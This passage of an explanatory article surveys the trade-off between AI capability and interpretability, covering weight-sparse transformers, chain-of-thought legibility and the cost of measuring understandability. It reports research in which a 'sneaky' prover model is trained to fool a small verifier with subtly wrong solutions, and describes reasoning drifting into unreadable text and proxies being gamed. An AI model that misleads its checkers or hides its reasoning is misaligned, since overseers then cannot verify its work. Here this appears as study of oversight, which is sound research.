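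A chip designed for sparse models could do better. But Gao and colleagues argue that it still couldn't match a dense chip, because it would need space for wires that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and a dense chip can use that space for more arithmetic units.

The rest of the cost comes from optimisation, the process of finding good weights. To decide which connections to restore, training calculates the effect of changing each weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that are zero. It also stores running averages for every weight, and storing these averages for only the most important weights made the models worse. The models learn better if they start dense, which would be very expensive for a large model. Many neurons also end up never activating.

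The two causes are hard to separate, because the way the researchers optimise the models also stopped them from using the faster, zero-skipping calculations during training. They don't say how much each cause contributes, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose a sparse model has 1 billion weights, of which 10 million are nonzero, and predicts text as well as a dense model with 5 million weights. Counting only arithmetic, the cost of running it would be:

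| How the chip treats the zeros | Cost compared with the dense model |
| --- | --- |
| Multiplies them at full speed | 1,000 million / 5 million = 200 times |
| Skips them, at about 1/16.5 of full speed | 16.5 × 10 million / 5 million = 33 times |
| Skips them at full speed | 10 million / 5 million = 2 times |

In this example, having few connections only doubles the arithmetic, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from using chips that suit dense models. If the real figures were similar, most of the inefficiency of running a sparse model would come from hardware, and very little from any inherent conflict between understanding and capability. Training would still take a lot of compute until someone found a more efficient way to choose which connections to restore.

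The paper concludes that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Leo Gao, its first author, later called the figure of 100 to 1,000 quite pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on getting the method to work at all and hadn't tried very hard to make it efficient. Gao expected that the gap could shrink a lot but still thought the method was unlikely to catch up with the best ways of training. A tenfold improvement would cut the cost in the example above to between $10 million and $100 million, which is still far more than $1 million.

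Gao also thought that a readable model would be very valuable for research even if it were 100 times behind the best ones. The paper describes a similar goal, a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Nobody seems to have come close yet. Barez and colleagues report that sparse training still takes much more computation than ordinary training.

### Describing single weights

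Each circuit that Gao and colleagues studied belongs to one task, and a weight in it may do something else in other contexts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a short description can cover what a single weight does across all the text a model normally sees.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those positions, each as a short Python function. To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The description also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, because otherwise a description that covered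 every position would pass.

Removing one weight from a model by Gao and colleagues raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring the weight at only the words "import" and "from" undid the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else undid none of it. A neuron in the same model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate descriptions, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

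The researchers applied the test to four models. Two of them, one sparse and one dense, share a design and come from earlier work by J. Drori. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on text that hadn't been used to write the descriptions:

| Model | Passed one test | Passed reliably over ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
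| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the single test. The stricter test lowers all the shares but makes the difference between sparse and dense models much larger. The shares changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

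These percentages cover only nonzero weights, so they understate the advantage of sparse models. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero and need no explanation. If the rates hold throughout, then for every million weights, about 18,000 of the sparse model's 20,000 nonzero weights lack a reliable description, compared with about 985,000 weights in the dense model.

Even so, most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strict test. Some may have a clear role that the test can't capture, because the descriptions could refer only to tokens, not meanings, and rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that the descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does. Someone who knows that a weight matters after "import" still has to find out what it contributes to the prediction.

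### Less expensive restrictions

Other researchers have tried restrictions that lower capability much less. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer's layers share, into two parts. Only attention can change one part, and only the layers of neurons can change the other. The design also limits how attention heads exchange information. In a model with 29 million weights, the loss was 8% higher than an ordinary model's when the heads were completely separate, and 2.5% higher when they could exchange limited information.

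Another option is to keep the connections but let only a few neurons be active at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal at each token. They had a language model describe 100 neurons and then use each description to pick out new passages that activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

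The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to reach that loss, so making the neurons readable required eight times the width. The extra width also requires more computation, because the sparse model has to calculate the activity of all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight. Korznikov and colleagues are still optimistic about larger models, because they found that a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times the width to perform as well. But larger models may not gain as much in readability, since Tigges and colleagues already got 95% in a similar test on an ordinary model with about 35 billion weights.

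Training from scratch may also be avoidable. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to train an existing model further so that its attention heads attend to fewer tokens, while keeping its performance. The original and sparse versions of a toy model both added two-digit numbers correctly, but the sparse version used a circuit that was easy to interpret.

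In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company Guide Labs reports on a much larger example, its own 8-billion-weight language model, Steerling-8B. Just before the output, an extra module splits the model's internal activity into three parts: about 33,000 concepts with human labels, which the company attached to more than a trillion tokens of training text; about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels; and a remainder that nobody has interpreted. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, so a user can see which concepts favoured a word.

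On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six older open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs concludes that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. But the comparison doesn't show how much the extra module lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training data and other parts of their design. An ordinary model with the same size, data and training would be a better comparison.

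The company did make such comparisons on smaller models, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation, and reports a "small, fixed" penalty that doesn't grow with scale. This is encouraging, but it's hard to use to estimate the penalty for a large model. The module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B, so it severely handicaps the small ones. As the models grow, the handicap shrinks and their loss falls unusually fast. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that the interpretable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to this handicap.

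The clearest sign of a conflict comes from another Guide Labs experiment, which removed the uninterpreted remainder so that the concepts would fully account for every prediction. This lowered capability so much that the company kept the remainder. In Steerling-8B, the two kinds of concept together account for about 88% of the contributions to the output, and many of those concepts have no human label.

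The results for ordinary models in this study also let us roughly convert a higher loss into an equivalent reduction in computation, so that we can compare the different methods. The ordinary models' loss fell in proportion to (computation)^(−0.06). At that rate, a loss 8% higher, as in the strictest version from Kerce and Fox, is like training with about 3.6 times less computation (1.08^(1/0.06)). A loss 2.5% higher is like training with about 1.5 times less. The models and data are too different for these numbers to be precise, but both are far below the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models.

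The methods that need less compute also explain less. Steerling-8B's module shows which concepts contributed to a prediction, but an ordinary, densely connected transformer computes how active each concept should be. The module can therefore show that a concept such as "planning" raised a word's score, but not how the network identified planning as the subject of the text. The string-closing circuit shows that kind of computation connection by connection.

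## Readable reasoning against correct answers

Following a circuit connection by connection takes special tools and a lot of time, but anyone can read the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Its legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check it. Even a legible chain of thought may not faithfully describe what the network did.

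Models first learn to write by predicting human text, so their reasoning starts out looking human. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the outputs that earned a high reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer, so the reward often depends only on whether that answer is correct. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that such training puts no constraint on the reasoning except that it help produce the correct answer.

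The method in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how this works. For each question, the model writes 16 outputs. If output *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes every token in an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right output gets the same 1.73 whether its reasoning is ten clear steps or a page of gibberish.

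Developers usually add a small penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, which slows any change in style. But when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in that paper, it replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the style could still change a lot over the full 10,400 steps.

### School mathematics in 45 seconds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured how rewarding a model only for right answers affects people who read its solutions. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right.

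The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower with the trained model's and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their performance fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

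Some of this decline probably comes from length alone, since a longer solution leaves less time for each step. The contractors were warned that they might not have time to read everything. The test shows how well people can check solutions in a hurry, and readers with more time might do better.

### A game between two models

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the solutions readable by training the large model, called the prover, against a small model called the verifier. The verifier took about a thousandth as much computation to pretrain. The training goes as follows:

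1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions while the verifier stays fixed. At random, its instructions tell it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting weights and begin the next round.

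The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weak points. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The right answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, which is easy to catch. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to check the question to find the mistake.

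The exact reward explains how this training can lower accuracy. For a batch of solutions to one problem, the researchers subtract the average verifier score from each score. A solution below the average gets −1, whether or not it is right. A solution above the average gets its score as a reward if it suits the prover's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Four invented solutions would earn:

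| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, convincing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is right, but the helpful prover gets no more reward for it than for the fourth. If the prover can solve a problem only in a way that the verifier can't follow, training discourages that solution.

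Kirchner and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the helpful prover more for any right answer than for any wrong one, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

### The legibility tax

After the last round, the contractors could judge whether the helpful prover's solutions were correct about as well as they could for the starting model's. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

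In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% after training with the game and 80% after training for correctness alone, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model got about 40% of answers right.

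Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic. The prover wrote a single text that had to be both its own working and an explanation for the reader. If it could work in private first and then write a clear solution, it might lose less accuracy or none. Kim and Lee build on this idea by training a second model to translate finished solutions into checkable ones. Kirchner's team could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. They don't know of a principled way to choose when to stop, but without such comparisons the three models give only a rough idea of the frontier.

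The loss of accuracy can also be larger. Kim and Lee ran a similar game on a smaller scale with Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The starting model solved 9.6% of the problems. Training only for correctness raised that to 57.0%, while training with the game raised it to 22.3%, about a quarter of the improvement. They didn't test legibility on people, and they also suspect that the lack of private working contributed to the lower accuracy.

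Rewarding better reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment on the same collection of school problems, in which people labelled the errors in solutions. Models trained with feedback on the steps were about as accurate as models trained with feedback only on the final answers, and they less often reached a right answer through wrong steps. Correct steps remove one obstacle to checking, though they can still be hard to read. The drawback is that people have to label the steps.

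School problems are also too easy to show how much accuracy recent models would lose by making their reasoning readable. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that recent reasoning models get at least 90% right on a similar test in several widely used languages. A 20-point loss on such problems would be surprising now, so the loss needs to be measured on harder ones.

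### Why the verifier's size matters

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier. Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a verifier that had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. In one sample, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define some useful concepts, then changed the ages of Aliya's family into dollar amounts and gave 385 as the answer.

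A very weak verifier may be unable to follow the mathematics. In that case, it has to score solutions by their surface features, and the prover learns to produce those features.

A verifier as large as the prover failed in a different way. Training with it produced strong provers whose solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting the sneaky prover from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that when the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Another possible reason is that a large verifier can solve many of the problems itself. It can then recognise a right answer without clear steps, so training rewards the prover less for writing them.

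The researchers couldn't rule out that better training settings would improve the results at the extreme sizes. But if the pattern is real, developers who use a small model as a stand-in for a human reader would have to choose, as provers improve, a verifier strong enough to check the work but weak enough to need an explanation. That choice also affects which people can follow the solutions.

### Keeping to one language

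DeepSeek's R1-Zero model became a well-known example of this conflict in 2025. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between required tags. Its accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

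language reward = words in the target language / all words

If 950 of the 1,000 words in a model's reasoning about an English question are English, this reward is 0.95. A page of meaningless English would get the full reward of 1, so it measures only a small part of legibility.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in programming. The company accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text.

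A reader of English may not notice any problem when a model switches to English, but a reader of Ukrainian will. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes what happened when researchers translated school mathematics problems into five languages and rewarded small models only for right answers. The results for Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, were:

| Language of the problems | Accuracy before and after | Share of reasoning in that language, before and after |
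| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Japanese | 56.0% → 62.6% | 97.0% → 96.4% |
| Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |

The advantage formula explains the switch to English. The model occasionally reasons in English, and if those attempts succeed more often than others, training makes English more likely. In the Ukrainian run, adding a language reward almost completely prevented the switch but somewhat reduced the gain in accuracy.

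The Thai result shows that a model can improve a lot without switching languages. But another model in the same experiments, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, switched to English when trained in Thai. Its accuracy in Thai rose by 31.7 points, compared with 7.5 or less in the four languages where it didn't switch.

Qi and colleagues restricted the language only after training, by starting the model's reasoning with a sentence in the user's language. On hard contest problems, this raised the share of reasoning in that language from 46% to 98% for a model with 32 billion weights, but lowered its accuracy from 26% to 17%. On school problems, its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

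In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) prevented QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, from using any English words when it answered questions in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on one set of mathematics problems but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers think the model reasons better in Chinese on the exam questions and switches to English out of a habit that usually helps.

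The losses seem to be smaller when developers impose the restriction during training, as DeepSeek did. The models and problems differ too much for a firm comparison, but the difference is plausible because a model trained under a restriction can learn to work within it. Blocking English in a finished model prevents it from reasoning in the way its training reinforced. Much of the loss probably also reflects the training data, which for most models contain far more worked mathematics in English than in Ukrainian or Thai.

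### How readable current models are

It is easy to measure how much of a model's reasoning is in English, but a model can write in English and still skip steps that a reader needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested for this by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and asking them to finish the problem. The study covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models.

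The main score is the weak models' average accuracy as they read more of the strong model's reasoning. Suppose a weak model gets 20% right after reading a quarter of the text, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, for an average of 50%. If the strong model leaves out most of the work and states the answer only at the end, the weak model might get 10%, 10%, 10% and 80%, for an average of 27.5%.

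More accurate models tended to help the weak models less, with a correlation of −0.39 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But some models did well on both measures, which suggests that the conflict isn't strict. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1, close behind it in accuracy, ranked third for helpfulness.

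Those two models wrote long, repetitive reasoning, which is tiring to read. Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B, which came second for helpfulness, averaged 5,716. No model ranked in the top three on every measure, and the measures also included length, repetition and changes of plan. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers show users only summaries of the reasoning, so these results may not apply to the most capable systems.

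People seem to judge R1's reasoning much less favourably than the weak models' results would suggest. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed each of 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning about events that overlap in time. One kind was R1's text, two were another model's summaries and explanations of it, and the last came from a simple program that picked out the relevant facts. On a scale of 1 to 5, people who read R1's text rated their understanding at 3.46 and the mental effort at 4.65. Those who read the program's text rated them at 4.56 and 2.31.

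The researchers also fine-tuned four small models on each kind of text. R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four, and the program's text was among the worst. R1's text was also longer and contained more worked reasoning to learn from, so this doesn't show that being hard to read made it useful. But it is a reason to be cautious about using small models in place of people. Kirchner and colleagues found that text written for a small verifier was also easier for people, while here people least liked the text that helped small models most.

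Human examples can make reasoning clearer before reinforcement learning starts, though some of the improvement may not last. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on worked examples made reasoning more varied in wording and more likely to include concrete steps and explicit calculations. Training with added rewards did not preserve the varied wording.

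### Whether the odd text is useful

Making a model write normally will lower its accuracy if the strange text in its reasoning helps it find the answer, but not if that text is only a by-product of training.

Some language mixing does seem to help. Li and colleagues followed another model during reinforcement learning and found that it switched languages more as training continued. Its attempts that mixed languages were right more often than its other attempts at the same problem, so training reinforced them. Mixing could plausibly help because, for example, the English word "undefined" is a single token with a clear mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous. When the researchers used a small classifier to choose when QwQ-32B-Preview should switch, the model's accuracy rose by 2.92 points.

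Other switches are probably less useful. The same model often switched to English when it was stuck on a hard problem, and usually still failed. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce more mixing than other training. In Li and colleagues' tests, R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although only R1 had a language reward. Their result is the opposite of DeepSeek's, and they suggest that the way they generated the answers may be the reason.

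The strangest examples come from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that this is an efficient private language, since there would be little reason to repeat a word in one. On this view, o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

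The advantage formula makes such drift plausible because it gives the same credit to every token in a successful output, so a useless phrase gains as much as the step that solved the problem. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong outputs, the gains and losses roughly cancel. But chance can still make it more common, and the reward doesn't reverse that. Some researchers think o3's repeated words came mainly from later safety training. If so, the repetition is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding right answers.

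Even meaningless text can help a model, probably because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tested the limits of this effect by training models on well-formed reasoning that belonged to a different problem. As the problems required more operations, these models fell sharply behind models trained on the right reasoning. So on harder problems the content of the reasoning matters, which limits how much of it can turn into filler without lowering accuracy. People may still be unable to read the rest, since a private shorthand could carry the same content.

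## The cost and reliability of measuring understandability during training

Training can reward right answers because a computer can check them instantly and at almost no cost. Judging whether a solution is understandable requires a reader. The contractors who checked school mathematics for OpenAI had 45 seconds per solution. At that pace, a million judgements would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

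Training a reasoning model can easily produce that many solutions. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 outputs for each question. If each step had used only one question, a person spending 45 seconds on each output would have needed 2,080 hours, or a year of 40-hour weeks. The real run used many questions per step, so reviewing every output would have taken many times longer.

Working out what happens inside a network is slower still. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each sparse circuit they explained by hand, and they had picked simple ones. At that rate, their 20 tasks would take one researcher 20 days for each version of a model, and comparing ten versions would take 200 days.

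Small improvements are also hard to detect, because readers make mistakes. Suppose readers judge 70% of a model's solutions correctly, and a developer wants to know whether a new version raises this to 72%. If each version gets *n* judgements, the difference between the two results has a standard error (its typical random error) of about

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / *n*)

For a 2-point difference to be twice as large as this, *n* has to be 4,200. The two versions together then need 8,400 judgements, or 105 hours of reading at 45 seconds each. Detecting a 2-point change in the model's own accuracy takes a similar number of test problems, but a computer marks them in seconds.

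Training a model on readers' verdicts would take far more attempts than training it on the usual loss, even if the readers were free and tireless. The training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the loss, but not how it affects a reader's verdict, so it can only try variations, collect verdicts and favour the variations that did well.

### More code than reviewers can read

Software companies already have too few people to read their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers have accepted into the program.

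By April 2026, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
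| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The number of merged pull requests reflected the faster output but not the change in who was reading the code.

Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, so the study found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. That is weak evidence of understanding, since code that nobody understands can run well for a long time. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully. The study covered a single company with unusually generous AI budgets, so the figures may not be typical.

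### Two early substitutes

In 2018, two research groups tried to work around the shortage of readers with methods suited to the small models of the time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues asked people for very few judgements. They trained many models and kept those that predicted well enough. Then they measured how long people took to work out what one of these models would predict, treating a quick response as a sign that the model was understandable. They used the results to estimate how quickly people would respond to similar models, and tested the most promising one next.

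This can greatly reduce the amount of testing. If 500 models are accurate enough and each needs 200 timed answers, testing all of them takes 100,000 answers, while testing ten takes 2,000. But the method only chooses among models that ordinary training has already produced. It also measures how fast people predict a model's output, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a display can make people better at prediction but worse at noticing errors. Lage and colleagues found that different easily computed measures of interpretability seemed to suit different datasets, so relying on any one of them is risky.

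Wu, Hughes and colleagues removed the human reader altogether in *Beyond Sparsity* (2018). They measured how large a decision tree has to be to imitate a network. If the tree settles 60% of cases after two questions and the other 40% after five, the average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 questions. Training then minimizes

loss + *λ* × (average number of questions)

With *λ*, the weight on simplicity, set to 0.01, the tree in the example adds 0.032 to the score.

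Building a tree gives no formula for how each weight should change, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the number of questions from the first network's weights. They had to keep building real trees to train this estimator. The approach worked for small networks that made predictions from data such as patients' records. It would not work for a language model with 8 billion weights, because the estimator would need 8 billion inputs and no tree of a readable size could imitate the model. A small tree can also contain questions that make no sense to a doctor.

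For large networks, researchers now mostly count parts of the network or have language models do the reading.

### Counting connections

The number of edges in a circuit is a proxy for understandability that a computer can calculate without a human reader. Calculating it at every training step would still take too much compute, because each task needs its own search for a circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore limited the number of nonzero weights during training and counted the edges afterwards, so their training used neither the edge count nor a person's understanding.

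An edge count also doesn't measure whether the edges have roles that anyone can describe. In the best sparse model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, only 15% of nonzero weights reliably passed their test for a short description. A circuit of nine edges without clear roles may be as hard to follow as a circuit of ninety.

### Language models as readers

Language models can write the missing descriptions, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. One model describes what activates a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder feature, and a second model tests the description on new passages.

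Writing a description costs very little. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts it at about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and about $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. Testing the description costs more because a second model has to judge many passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, $5 to write the descriptions and $45 to score them. Each kind of test used 100 passages per feature.

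That comes to about 9 cents per feature. A person who spent 90 seconds on each feature, about as long as evaluators took in the softmax linear unit experiments, would need 13.5 hours for the same 540. At the same cost per feature, describing and testing all 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B once would cost about $42,500.

These 2025 prices will have changed along with the models, but they give a sense of scale. A team could check 540 features at 100 points during a training run for about $5,000. Checking them after each of 10,000 updates would cost $500,000. A team could therefore afford to monitor a run with language models, but scoring every update with them would still be expensive.

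The result depends heavily on the passages in the test. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "Tuesday" and its description is "days of the week". Hardly any random passages mention a weekday, so the description passes easily, but it fails if the test includes passages about Friday. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test, with 50 random passages and up to 50 in which a similar feature is active but the described one isn't. Two open models from different companies write the descriptions, and each tests the other's. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for neuron descriptions came from comparisons with random text, so some of those descriptions may be too broad.

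A scorer can also do well without using the description. If most activating passages are program code and most non-activating passages are news, the scorer can tell them apart without knowing what the feature does. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in these test data.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that the choice of writer also affects the score. The score can therefore rise because the network is more readable or only because the writer is better.

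Roytburg and colleagues found that reward models, which are networks trained to score outputs in place of people, don't reward legibility in written reasoning. Developers could instead train a special judge, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their small verifier, but reasoning that a small model can follow may still be hard for people to follow.

### Why optimising a proxy makes it less reliable

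A proxy for understandability can be accurate enough to compare a few models and still fail as a training target. Its score reflects both real understandability and measurement error, so training for high scores favors models the proxy overrates as well as models that are easier to understand.

Suppose that understandability and the proxy's error both vary between models with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are unrelated. The model with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 will score about 4.6 above average. About half of this is error, so the model's understandability is about 2.3 above average, which is still a large improvement.

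Now suppose that one model in 1,000 exploits a loophole that adds 10 to its score without making it easier to understand. A group of ten models has a 1% chance of including such a model. In a group of 1,000, the chance is 63%, and the model with the loophole will almost certainly score highest. That model is, on average, no more understandable than one picked at random, so picking the top scorer from 1,000 models gives a worse result on average than picking it from ten.

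Training searches far more than 1,000 possibilities, so it can find loopholes that nobody has seen in a sample of ordinary models. (People often call this Goodhart's law, after an economist who noticed that statistics become unreliable once governments try to control them.)

### Circuits that look right but aren't

Searching a weight-sparse model for the fewest nodes that can still do a task can give misleading results, because the resulting circuit looks readable largely because it is small. A researcher repeated Gao and colleagues' work using models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Many of the circuits also seemed easy to interpret, but further tests showed that they could misrepresent what the models were doing.

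One test used a nonsense task. In the normal version, a model reads the start of a sentence, such as "when Rita went home,", and must continue with "she" rather than "he". The researcher changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense rule was harder to find, but 30 is still small.

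Suppose four nodes change a model's preference for "is" after a male name by +2, +1, −1 and −2. These effects cancel out, so the model has no preference. A search that is allowed to remove any node can keep the first two and delete the others, leaving a preference of +3 that the full model doesn't have.

LayerNorm, the rescaling step that let the softmax linear units recover their performance, can similarly make a circuit misleading. Removing most of a network weakens the remaining signal, which the last LayerNorm then amplifies. A few nodes can therefore seem strong enough to decide the answer even though they had little effect in the full model. When the researcher kept the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits became much larger.

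Other circuits did a real task but used a different method from the full model's. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head that attended mainly to the name in the full model attended equally to every word. This worked only because the circuit's remaining nodes responded to almost nothing except names. Some nodes also represented different things in the circuit than in the full model. For example, one node separated questions from other sentences only in the circuit.

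The most practical test was whether a circuit predicts the model's behaviour in new situations. In a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The circuit search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get all of these right by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The two methods give different answers when both people are men or both are women.

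The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it can't have been relying only on the opposite-gender trick. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs found a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of those circuits gave the right word a probability close to zero when the genders matched. Anyone who had studied one of them would have wrongly predicted that the full model fails in those cases.

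The fault lies in how the search finds circuits, so these results don't show that weight-sparse training is a bad idea. They also don't apply exactly to the circuits Gao and colleagues described, because Gao's team froze removed nodes at their average activity, while the replication set them to zero to get smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that using the averages might have been more faithful, although even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao's team did check that a model needs its circuit's nodes, but those nodes could still work differently in the full network.

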